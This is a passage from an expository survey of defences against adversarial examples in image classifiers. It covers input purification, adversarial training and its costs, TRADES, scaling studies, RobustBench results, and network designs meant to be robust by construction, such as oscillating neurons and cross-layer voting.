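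*AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 55.90% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, up from 47.90% for an earlier purifier. Its best ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, was 29.91%.

Most of these tests use small photographs with one object in the middle. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on the inputs of AI agents, including full-resolution web pages, where the answer may depend on one small element. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, a purifier that first resized the image reduced clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for one that worked at the original resolution.

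The same work compared a fixed noise level with SSNI, a method that estimates how much noise each input needs. When both lost the same amount of clean accuracy, the fixed level kept 18.3 points more robust accuracy. The paper therefore argues that future purifiers should avoid estimating the perturbation and should beat JPEG and the other lightweight filters for the same loss of clean accuracy.

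## The case for retraining on adversarial examples

Adversarial training moves the network's boundary between cats and dogs, whereas an input filter leaves it within a few brightness steps of most cat photographs. At each training step, an attack alters the images to raise the network's loss as much as the budget allows, and the network then learns the correct labels for the altered images. If the network classifies every allowed version of an image correctly, an attacker who keeps to the budget cannot make it misclassify that image.

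Supporters also point to the method's record. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) argue that adversarial training has consistently withstood adaptive attacks while most other defences have been broken, and that the remaining problem is how much computation it needs. The RobustBench leaderboard gives some support to the claim about attacks. It lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with no added components, the two figures differ by at most 0.13 points, though for most of these networks the leaderboard lists no attack beyond AutoAttack. By contrast, when a differential-equation block was added to an adversarially trained model, the combined network's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% once testers also tried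 adversarial examples generated against the model without the block.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss low over the training images. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the threat model allows, and E is the average over images x and labels y. PGD approximates the inner maximum, which is the attack, and training performs the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues stress that a low value of this objective would guarantee a low loss for every allowed change, not just for the attacks someone had tried. In practice, the guarantee depends on how close the attack gets to the true maximum, and it covers only the training images.

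For the linear classifier described earlier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. An attacker can lower the correct class's score by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, so training has to maximise the score that remains. Suppose each of the 3,072 inputs favours the correct class by only 0.02 on average and has a weight of 0.01. Together they add 0.61 to the score, so ordinary training will use them, but an attacker with ε = 8/255 can subtract 0.96. If one further input favours the correct class by 0.3 and has a weight of 2, it adds 0.60 and the attacker can subtract only 0.06 of that. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weights on evidence weaker than ε and relies on stronger evidence. The weak evidence does help to classify clean images, which is one reason robust networks are less accurate on them.

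Deep networks face the same pressure, but their inner maximum has no known closed form. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks also need more capacity. A decision boundary that stays some distance from every image has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the images, and small networks could not represent it.

The loss is also an imperfect measure of misclassification, because a wrong answer can have a lower loss than a right one. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two rivals 0.35 and 0.25 classifies the input correctly with a loss of 0.92. If it instead gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55, the loss falls to 0.80 even though the answer is now wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore splits the problem into two levels, so that the attacker and the trainer can optimise different quantities.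 The resulting attack, BETA, matched AutoAttack almost exactly with 30 steps and no restarts.

### One training step and what it costs

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, use a typical recipe for CIFAR-10, with 128 images per batch, a budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255. One update of the weights goes as follows:

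1. Start each image from a random point inside the budget.
2. Take the ten PGD steps, each of which needs one forward and one backward pass. Eight steps are enough to carry a value from one end of its allowed range to the other.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, run the network forward and backward once more with the correct labels, and update the weights.

The last step ignores that the altered images depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the attack finds the exact maximum of a smooth function. Ten steps of PGD on a typical network do not meet those conditions, but the method works anyway.

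Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure compute in forward passes. An ordinary update takes about 3, because it needs one forward pass and a backward pass equivalent to about two more, which computes gradients for both the layers' inputs and the weights. An attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights, so its backward pass takes about 1 and the whole step about 2. The last row below is their count for TRADES, a variant explained later, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic.

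| Training method | Attack | Weight update | Total | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One-step (FGSM) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Three-step PGD | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Ten-step PGD | 20 | 3 | 23 | 7.7 |
| Ten-step TRADES | 21 | 6 | 27 | 9 |

A single training run on ImageNet already takes a lot of compute, so adversarial training there often uses fewer PGD steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four robust ImageNet networks, all trained with three-step PGD at 4/255.

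### Why old adversarial examples are not enough

The training program discards the altered images after each update. In 100 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it trains the network on five million adversarial examples, each generated using the network's current weights.

An existing model can be retrained by fine-tuning, which starts from the finished model instead of random weights but still runs the attack at every update, so it keeps the min-max objective. Fine-tuning can take far fewer updates because the model already recognises the objects. Pre-training may also make the final model more robust. On RobustBench, a 2019 network pre-trained before adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 54.92% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. However, the designs differ slightly, and the pre-training used additional images.

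A procedure that needs less computation is to attack the finished model once, add the resulting images to the training set, and train as usual. The linear example shows why this gives little protection. The original attack moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight. Suppose that training on those images flips the signs of half the weights. The old perturbation now raises half the terms and lowers the other half, so its total effect is zero. But the weights are as large as before, so a new attack on them still moves the score by 0.96. The allowed changes to a CIFAR-10 image form a box with 2^3,072 corners, and a stored adversarial example is one point in it. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on adversarial examples from other networks failed against white-box PGD.

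### One-step training and its collapse

Using shorter attacks reduces the computation needed to generate fresh adversarial examples during training. An FGSM attack takes one step, so each update needs less than twice the computation of an ordinary training update. This works well at first, but accuracy under PGD can then fall almost to zero, often within a single pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM keeps climbing. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

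The network has learned to resist the one-step attack, FGSM, by distorting its loss surface. For example, the loss might be 0.2 at the original image, 3.0 halfway to the edge of the perturbation budget, and 0.1 at the edge. FGSM moves straight to the edge, where the loss is only 0.1, so training has little to correct. PGD moves in small steps and finds the peak. This effect, called gradient masking, is caused by the training itself and does not show up in the training loss.

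Johnson and Rim describe two repairs. One starts FGSM from a random point and raises and lowers the learning rate in a cycle. The other penalises the network when the gradients at nearby points disagree, since one large step is reliable only where the gradient barely changes. Other researchers kept several attack steps and reused computation, either by sharing one backward pass between the attack and the weight update or by confining most of the attack's work to the network's first layer. RobustBench has CIFAR-10 scores for all four:

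| Method | Network | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Shared backward pass | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11 | 41.47 |
| Attack confined to first layer | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.20 | 44.83 |
| One step, random start | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34 | 43.21 |
| One step, aligned gradients | PreActResNet-18 | 79.84 | 43.93 |

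The one-step methods nearly match the original multi-step result with a much smaller network, but that baseline is old. Later multi-step training brought a similarly small network to 52.48% without extra data, so the savings from one-step training still come with a loss of about nine points.

Johnson and Rim try to remove the inner search for adversarial examples. For any image, a network with standard ReLU units switches some units on and others off. As long as that pattern holds, the network multiplies the image by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. Switching one unit changes the matrix by a term that responds to a single direction in the space of images. They use this structure to extract at most L − 1 sensitive directions from a network with L layers, relying only on quantities that the forward pass has already computed. Training then penalises the network for responding along those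 directions.

On MNIST, the directions seemed to be the ones attackers use. Removing them from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. The penalty takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, and the trained networks matched three-step PGD training up to an ℓ2 change of 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm. For a typical MNIST digit that is about 0.19, enough to change one pixel by a fifth of its range. Multi-step training did better against larger changes. Johnson and Rim make no claims beyond MNIST, so there is no basis yet for expecting the penalty to replace PGD on photographs.

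### TRADES

Training only on attacked images asks the network to be right and to be stable in a single term. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates the two:

CE(f(x), y) + β · max_(δ∈S) KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the network's output probabilities are before and after the attack, and does not use the correct label. A larger β makes the network more stable but usually less accurate on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues use β = 5.

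If a network gives a clean cat picture 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", the first term is 0.11. If the attack shifts the probabilities to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23, which becomes 1.13 when multiplied by β. Nearly all of the loss then comes from the change in the prediction, even though the answer is still "cat". A network that gave every image the same probabilities would have a divergence of zero, and only the first term keeps training from producing such a network.

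The attack now maximises the divergence. This requires the network's output on the clean image, which is why the compute table lists an extra forward pass. The attack has to start from a random point because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

On RobustBench, TRADES scores 53.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' original method using the same network design. TRADES has about two points lower clean accuracy. Not all of the nine-point difference under attack comes from its new loss function.

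### Robust overfitting

During a long adversarial training run, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, but accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines. This is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and also affects multi-step training. A simple remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the peak. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter reported that ordinary PGD training with early stopping could match most of the newer methods. Their network scores 53.42% on RobustBench, slightly above TRADES, though it is also wider.

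"Hard" labels, which assign all the probability to the correct class, may be part of the problem. Gonçalves and colleagues cite work that attributes the problem to these labels and replaces them with softer probabilities. Softer labels make sense for images that an attack has made ambiguous. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training image labelled "horse" that, after ten PGD steps, looks like something between a horse and a dog. A network can learn to be fully certain about that image only by memorising it. Bartoldson and colleagues soften the labels slightly in their own recipe and average the weights over the course of training.

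### More data, including invented data

Training on more images directly reduces robust overfitting. A network can learn to classify every point in the box around each of 50,000 training images correctly and still misclassify points in the boxes around new images. Learning a robust boundary also takes more examples than learning an ordinary one.

CIFAR-10 has a fixed number of labelled photographs, so researchers generate more. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 can produce millions of new pictures, each labelled with the class that was requested. It is a little surprising that training on these pictures works, since the generator learned from the same photographs, but each new picture gives the training attack another image to perturb.

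The quality of synthetic training images seems to matter more than their number. For the WideResNet-28-10 network, RobustBench lists 60.73% robust accuracy with 1 million synthetic images, 63.38% with 100 million, and 67.31% with 20 million from a better diffusion model. The three entries also differ in their training recipes, so the better diffusion model may not explain all of the gain.

### The 2024 scaling study

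By 2024, larger networks and more data had been improving adversarial training for years, and Bartoldson and colleagues set out to measure how far those improvements could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images at seven levels of quality, showing each network each image about once. The experiments took 238 training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

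They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other two quantities depend on image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when generated images match real ones statistically:

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Larger networks and datasets shrink the first two terms, but only better images can lower E′. A second fit gives robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L, where L is the loss.

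Their largest network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats, using over 10²¹ operations. With the best generator's FID of 1.65, the formula gives 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.56 ≈ 0.70, or an accuracy of about 74%. The network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record, and 93.68% on clean images.

Part of the gain came from using computation more efficiently, since earlier networks had been too large for the amount of data they were trained on. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million weights scored 71.59%, while the previous record holder, with 267 million, scored 70.69%.

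The formula predicts that making that largest network and its dataset ten times bigger would take a hundred times as much computation and add only about four points of accuracy. With no limit on computation, accuracy would level off near 84% with the best generator and near 90% with perfect synthetic images. An alternative formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same experiments gives a limit nearer 87% for perfect images. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

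The team also tested whether the missing 10% was due to the network. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. Assuming the people would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set was 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had left no recognisable object or had created a different one. Excluding these images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

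So a perturbation budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a small picture shows, and a model could get a perfect score on this test only by agreeing with labels that no longer fit. The close match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence. One is an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude of computation, and the other is based on three colleagues looking at pictures designed to fool a network rather than people.

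### The record in 2026

A few months after that study, MeanSparse appeared to raise the CIFAR-10 record to 75.28%. It adds an operator to an adversarially trained network that removes small variations of each internal feature around its average, on the theory that the attack depends on these variations more than the correct answer does. Bunzel still lists the resulting model as the most robust.

RobustBench has since revised the score. The operator is flat where it removes variations, so it blocks the gradients that AutoAttack follows. Testers got around this with BPDA, and accuracy fell below that of the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with a second CIFAR-10 network and, on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, with a third:

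| Original network | Original robust accuracy (%) | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | With MeanSparse, BPDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

The CIFAR-10 record therefore reverts to Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%, which led the leaderboard as of April 2026. No entry there is newer than 2024. Higher scores have been reported for some purifiers, but on different tests.

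Recent work on adversarial training has tended to focus on smaller networks. Gonçalves and colleagues added a module that rescales a ResNet-18's internal signals, and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, accuracy rose only from 44.28% to 47.28%. This gain is about two-thirds smaller, so some of the improvement under PGD was probably not robustness.

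Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply a network's activation function bends. Robust accuracy peaked when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, across three training methods and two network designs, although they trained each setting only once. The CIFAR-10 record holder uses an activation function whose largest second derivative is 0.5. Raising it may be an easy way to improve robustness, but Yu and colleagues did not test networks of the record holder's size.

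On ImageNet, progress through scale has been faster. The 30 models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images, and beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points, with similar gains for two other norms. The best leaderboard model at about that time scored 59.56%, which would put Wang's network near 71%. That is close to the best CIFAR-10 result. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, but the perturbation budget is half as large and the network had far more real photographs to train on.

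## The case for building robustness into the network

An input filter changes the images and adversarial training changes the weights, but both leave the network's design alone. A smaller group of researchers wants to change the design, so that ordinary training on clean images is enough to produce a robust network. Their argument has four premises:

1. An attacker who knows about a filter can attack through it.
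2. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and its protection depends on the attacks used during training.
3. People recognise attacked images without a filter and without practising on adversarial examples.
4. Networks with different structures resist attacks to different degrees, even after the same kind of training.

They conclude that a network's structure should supply the robustness.

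### How well the premises hold up

Past attacks on filters support the first premise. Athalye and colleagues broke the transformations that Guo and colleagues had designed to be hard to differentiate, and a plain blur is even easier to break because it has a usable gradient.

Habibi and colleagues estimate that training Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network took 1.43 × 10²¹ operations, 358 times as many as their own oscillating network needed. Most of that gap comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' larger network and dataset, since ten-step TRADES takes only about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Robustness also depends on the attack used in training. In one extreme case, a network that Guo and colleagues trained only on one-step FGSM examples had almost no resistance to DeepFool.

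The comparison with human vision is more speculative. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that attacks often transfer from one network to another but transfer less well to people. They suspect that eye movements are part of the reason. A network usually classifies one still picture, whereas a person sees a stream of slightly different ones. The eye makes constant small jumps of about 2 to 100 arcminutes, and the centre of the visual field can resolve about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest jump shifts the image by more than the finest visible detail. The usual explanation for these jumps is that they stop the image from fading on the retina, and the idea that they also protect against attack is a hypothesis.

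Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so people have only faced attacks designed for other systems. People also supply the labels that answers are scored against, which gives them an advantage. If human vision is robust, a lifetime of watching moving objects may explain it just as well as the structure of the brain does.

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) provide figures for the last premise in *First Line of Defense*. They ran AutoAttack on three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 1/255. All three classified 91–92% of clean images correctly, but their robust accuracy was 12.41% for a ResNet-20, 42.24% for an EfficientNet-B0 and 43.83% for a VGG-16. The training differed slightly, since the EfficientNet used a different optimiser, and a ResNet-20 is much smaller than a VGG-16. The budget is also an eighth of the usual 8/255, at which ordinary networks of very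 different designs all have robust accuracy at or near zero.

So structure has some effect on robustness, but this doesn't show that it can replace adversarial training. The case depends on whether anyone has built a network that is robust by design.

### Designs that only improve adversarial training

Much of the research on structure starts from networks that already use adversarial training. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) review this work in *NERO-Net*, including evidence that making the last stage of a residual network narrower and shallower can help, and that smooth activation functions do better than ReLU. Yu and colleagues found the best results when an activation function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. To find out why, they compared three families of functions, and the robustness curves nearly coincided when plotted against that second derivative, as long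 as it stayed below 15. The loss surface, as a function of the network's weights, was also flattest in the same 4 to 10 range. These results are useful to anyone who already plans to do adversarial training, but Valentim and colleagues object that they can't show how much robustness the structure would provide alone.

### An enlarged first layer

The simplest design that builds robustness into the network changes one layer. An ordinary ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 begins with 16 filters, each of which combines a 3 × 3 patch of pixels. Suresh and colleagues use 256 filters of 15 × 15 pixels, each nearly half as wide as the image, which increases the number of weights in the first layer from 432 to 172,800. They add max-pooling, which replaces each value in a filter's output with the largest value in the surrounding 5 × 5 square. They leave the rest of the network almost unchanged and train the model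 only on clean images.

A large filter can average over many pixels, so a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel mostly cancels out. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of the 25 values in each square, so changing one of the others has no effect unless the new value becomes the largest. Pooling can pass on the biggest change among its inputs at full size, but it never enlarges it. It also discards detail, which the extra filters are supposed to preserve.

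Suresh and colleagues tested every combination of the three changes, using 40-step PGD with a budget of 1/255:

| 15 × 15 filters | 256 filters | Max-pooling | Clean (%) | PGD, 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 91.26 | 27.22 |
| no | yes | no | 91.16 | 29.91 |
| no | no | yes | 88.35 | 45.37 |
| yes | no | no | 85.68 | 45.54 |
| yes | yes | no | 86.64 | 40.12 |
| no | yes | yes | 89.72 | 49.92 |
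| yes | no | yes | 80.99 | 51.71 |
| yes | yes | yes | 83.09 | 59.93 |

Larger filters and max-pooling each improve robustness considerably on their own. Extra filters do little alone and reduce robustness when added to large filters without pooling. They clearly help when combined with pooling, which fits the idea that they preserve detail pooling would otherwise lose.

As evidence that the layer removes noise, Suresh and colleagues measure how much the attack changes the network's features after the first residual block. Their measure, a variant of the signal-to-noise ratio, rises from 22.66 for the ordinary network to 89.92 for the full design. But this measure divides by the brightness of the input image rather than the size of the features, so a network could improve its score just by making all its features smaller, without becoming harder to fool.

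Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the new layer raised accuracy from 12.41% to 55.14%. Suresh and colleagues compare this with 36.47% for an adversarially trained ResNet-20, but that network was trained with one-step FGSM at 8/255, a much larger budget than the test used. In the longer version of the paper, *First line of defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2024), AutoAttack accuracy with the layer was 27.12% at 2/255, 2.97% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network has 44.04% accuracy at 8/255.

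With the layer, an attacker needs a budget of about 3.2/255, by linear interpolation, to reduce the network to the accuracy that the ordinary one has at 1/255. On ImageNet, though, Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the layer alone provides no native robustness. It helped there only in combination with adversarial training, so that result belongs with the work on width and activation functions.

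### Neurons that oscillate

A more radical approach replaces the neurons. In the 1970s and 1980s, the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto developed a model of how oscillators such as flashing fireflies fall into step. Each oscillator i has a phase θᵢ, its position in the cycle, which changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. A positive connection pulls the two phases together and a negative one pushes them towards opposite points in the cycle.

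Suppose two oscillators have the same natural speed, a connection strength of 1 in both directions, and phases of 0 and 0.5. The sine of 0.5 is about 0.48, so a time step of 0.1 moves the first forward by 0.048 and the second back by the same amount. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.40 and keeps shrinking with further steps. If an attack disturbs one oscillator, its neighbours pull its phase back towards theirs.

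Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, turned this into a neural network called AKOrN. Each neuron is an arrow of length 1 with N coordinates, and the network updates its direction in small steps:

Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj( cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ )

xᵢ ← (xᵢ + γΔxᵢ) / ‖xᵢ + γΔxᵢ‖

The matrix Ωᵢ rotates the arrow at its natural speed. The term cᵢ, which comes from the image or the previous layer, pulls the arrow in a particular direction. The matrices Jᵢⱼ connect it to other arrows. Proj(y) = y − ⟨y, xᵢ⟩xᵢ removes the part of the combined pull that points along the arrow, leaving only the part that turns it. The second line takes a step of size γ and restores the arrow's length to 1. Training sets Ω, J and γ. With N = 2, the arrow moves around a circle and the equation is close to Kuramoto's original.

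The CIFAR-10 network has three blocks. In each one, the arrows start in an initial state that may be random and go through three updates, with connections reaching across 9 × 9, 7 × 7 and 5 × 5 neighbourhoods in turn. A readout step then measures the lengths of weighted sums of arrows and passes them to the next block. These lengths depend mainly on how the arrows point relative to one another.

This network's accuracy was 58.91% under AutoAttack at 8/255, with gradients averaged over random draws, and 88.91% on clean images. A version with an attention layer in the last block had 51.56% accuracy under attack and 91.23% on clean images. A ResNet-18 with the same pre-training had 0% accuracy under attack and 94.41% on clean images. None of these networks was trained on adversarial examples.

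The oscillating networks fit clean images less well, which may be a sign of heavy regularisation, meaning restriction to simpler solutions. To test whether this explains their robustness, Miyato and colleagues added random noise to a ResNet's training images until its clean accuracy was about the same as AKOrN's. The noisy ResNets reached 22.3% and 25.5% under attack, compared with 64.9% for an AKOrN with 84.6% clean accuracy, so regularisation of this kind explains at most part of AKOrN's score.

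According to a result from physics, if the connections are symmetric and the natural speeds meet certain conditions, every update lowers a quantity called the energy, so the system tends to settle. AKOrN doesn't use symmetric connections because they made it perform worse, so this result doesn't cover the networks in the tests.

Another finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that neighbours pull one another into line. Removing Proj from the update changes only how far each arrow turns, since the second line still restores its length. For example, if an arrow points along (1, 0) and the pull is (3, 0.4), a full step turns it by about 22 degrees with Proj and about 6 without. Yet removing Proj cut accuracy under attack from 64.9% to 0.1%, although one might expect smaller turns to make the network less sensitive to an attack. Clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.9%.

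### Adding predictive pre-training

Habibi and colleagues kept AKOrN's neurons but changed how the network is trained. They first train it on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, in a stage called X-PhiNet. They make two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and train the network to predict the internal representation of one from that of the other. A further prediction has to match the representation of the original image. Ordinary training with labels then starts from a running average of the network's weights from this first stage.

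The purpose is to make the network produce similar representations for different views of the same object, which might also make it less sensitive to small perturbations. They tested the two ingredients separately, using AutoAttack-rand at 8/255 with 20 draws per gradient:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pre-training | 82.04 | 0.17 |
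| AKOrN | 84.99 | 64.98 |
| AKOrN with predictive pre-training | 86.81 | 76.63 |

Pre-training does not help an ordinary network, but it adds 11.65 points to AKOrN's score. On CIFAR-100, AKOrN with pre-training scored 50.44%. The result depends heavily on the pre-training method. In early trials with 400 passes through the data, a similar method, SimSiam, gave 74.80%, but another, BYOL, gave 46.15%, well below AKOrN without pre-training.

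The network's random starting state is not essential. A version with a fixed starting state had 76.81% accuracy under attack. The number of coordinates per neuron, on the other hand, is critical:

| Coordinates per neuron (N) | Updates per block | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 86.81 | 76.63 |
| 2 | 5 | 65.36 | 54.05 |
| 4 | 3 | 92.06 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 5 | 92.10 | 0.02 |

Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two coordinates bind the neurons so tightly that an attacker can't push them separately, while four leave enough freedom for the perturbation to avoid the consensus. They have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust.

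Training may also be less stable than the main result suggests. Five runs of the main design had a standard deviation of only 0.76 points, but in a wider search, two runs with identical listed settings reached 75.85% and 30.13% robust accuracy. The less robust run had the higher clean accuracy, 89.61% against 87.91%.

A sudden collapse like this has two possible explanations. The network may be robust only in a narrow range of settings, or the attack may fail in those settings for some reason unrelated to robustness. Miyato and colleagues noticed that with N = 2 the neurons fluctuate noisily from one update to the next instead of settling, which could make gradients less useful to an attacker. Only testing with stronger attacks can show which explanation is right.

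### Several resolutions and a vote across layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan start from the comparison with the eye. Their network receives four copies of each CIFAR-10 image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, all scaled to the same size. It shifts each copy randomly by up to three pixels, adds random noise, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. The copies enter together as 12 channels instead of the usual three, so most of the network can stay unchanged. A perturbation therefore has to fool the network at several resolutions and positions at once.

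Their other idea is to have the network take a vote across its layers, because an attack that fools one layer often doesn't fool the others. They attached a simple linear classifier to each layer of a ResNet-152 and attacked only the network's final output, at 8/255. When the final output changed from "dog" to "car", the classifiers on the earlier layers mostly still predicted "dog", and the probability of "car" rose only in the last few layers. Attacks on early or middle layers likewise had most of their effect near the layer under attack.

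An average is a poor way to count such votes, because one layer with an extreme score can outweigh the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method, CrossMax, limits that influence. It works as follows:

1. For each voter, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class gets zero.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any voter gave it.
3. For each class, take the median of the voters' scores, or the third-highest when the voters are layers of one network. The class with the largest result wins.

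Suppose three voters score "dog" and "car" at (4, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 12), and the last voter has been fooled. The averages are 2.3 and 5, so "car" wins. After step 1, the scores are (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−12, 0). Step 2 changes nothing because the highest score for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so "dog" wins.

The order of the steps matters. In a test with ten ordinary networks as voters and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the full method kept 22% accuracy. Reversing the first two steps gave 0%, as did using step 2 without step 1. Using step 1 alone gave 4%, no better than the plain median.

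The CIFAR-10 results below are for AutoAttack-rand at 8/255. AutoAttack-rand runs two attacks one after the other, and the last column is the share of images still classified correctly after both.

| Network | Test images | Clean (%) | Reported robust (%) | Left after both attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, four resolutions | 128 | 89.17 | 41.44 | 21.88 |
| The same with a vote across layers | 128 | 87.14 | 53.12 | 43.75 |
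| Three such networks voting together | 128 | 90.20 | 71.88 | 68.75 |
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch, vote across layers | 1,024 | 76.94 | 64.06 | 44.53 |

The reported figures are all higher than those in the last column. They appear to come from running the attacked images through the network again with fresh random noise, so that some are classified correctly by chance. The last column matters more against an attacker who can try repeatedly, and the choice of figure affects the comparison with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, three networks voting together had a reported accuracy of 48.16%, above the leaderboard's best of 42.67%, but only 37.32% of images survived both attacks.

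With 128 images, the sampling error on a score near 70% is about four percentage points. The ResNet-152 networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the claim to need no extra data strictly applies only to the ResNet-18.

Training had to use a very low learning rate. At a higher rate, the networks could reach the same clean accuracy but have little robustness, and robust accuracy peaked early in training before declining. As with AKOrN, the design allows robust solutions but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

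Fort and Lakshminarayanan see further support in the fact that attacks on their networks produce perturbations resembling parts of the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. They propose that any model with this property will be robust. The measurements on separate layers are weaker support because each attack targeted only one layer, and an attacker who knows about the vote will target all of them together.

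### Other native designs

Several other designs try to make ordinary training produce smoother filters. In 2023, Lukasik and colleagues penalised high frequencies in a network's filters during training, because adversarially trained networks rely more on low frequencies than ordinary ones. In the comparison by Suresh and colleagues, this penalty raised a ResNet-20's accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 12.41% to 29.14% and reduced clean accuracy by less than a point. The enlarged first layer improved robustness far more but reduced clean accuracy by about eight points. Two other methods in the same comparison, one that removes high frequencies when a network shrinks its feature maps and one that adds noisy patches to training images, scored slightly below the unmodified network.

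In 2020, Dapello and colleagues borrowed more directly from biology by placing a model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eye sees, in front of an ordinary network. The model's filters respond to edges of particular widths and orientations, with settings based on recordings from primates, and it adds randomness similar to that of real neurons. Training adjusts only the layers behind the model.

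Stable neural differential equations use the same intuition as oscillating neurons. A neural differential equation treats the network's internal state z as something that changes continuously, and a stable one draws z towards a resting point z\*. In the simplest case, dz/dt = −(z − z\*), and any small disturbance shrinks to 5% after three units of time. But the network needs different resting points for different classes, or it would give every image the same label. An attacker therefore only has to push the state far enough that it settles at the wrong resting point. The differential-equation block that lost seven points on the leaderboard was of this type. Other designs strictly limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input, which makes a proof of robustness possible.

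Valentim and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a robust structure. It started from an existing network and made random changes to the layers and connections over 100 generations, training each candidate on clean images for 10 to 30 minutes. The algorithm selected candidates by a score that combined clean accuracy with accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. They chose this weak attack because a stronger one would have reduced every candidate's accuracy under attack to nearly zero, making it hard to tell which were more robust.

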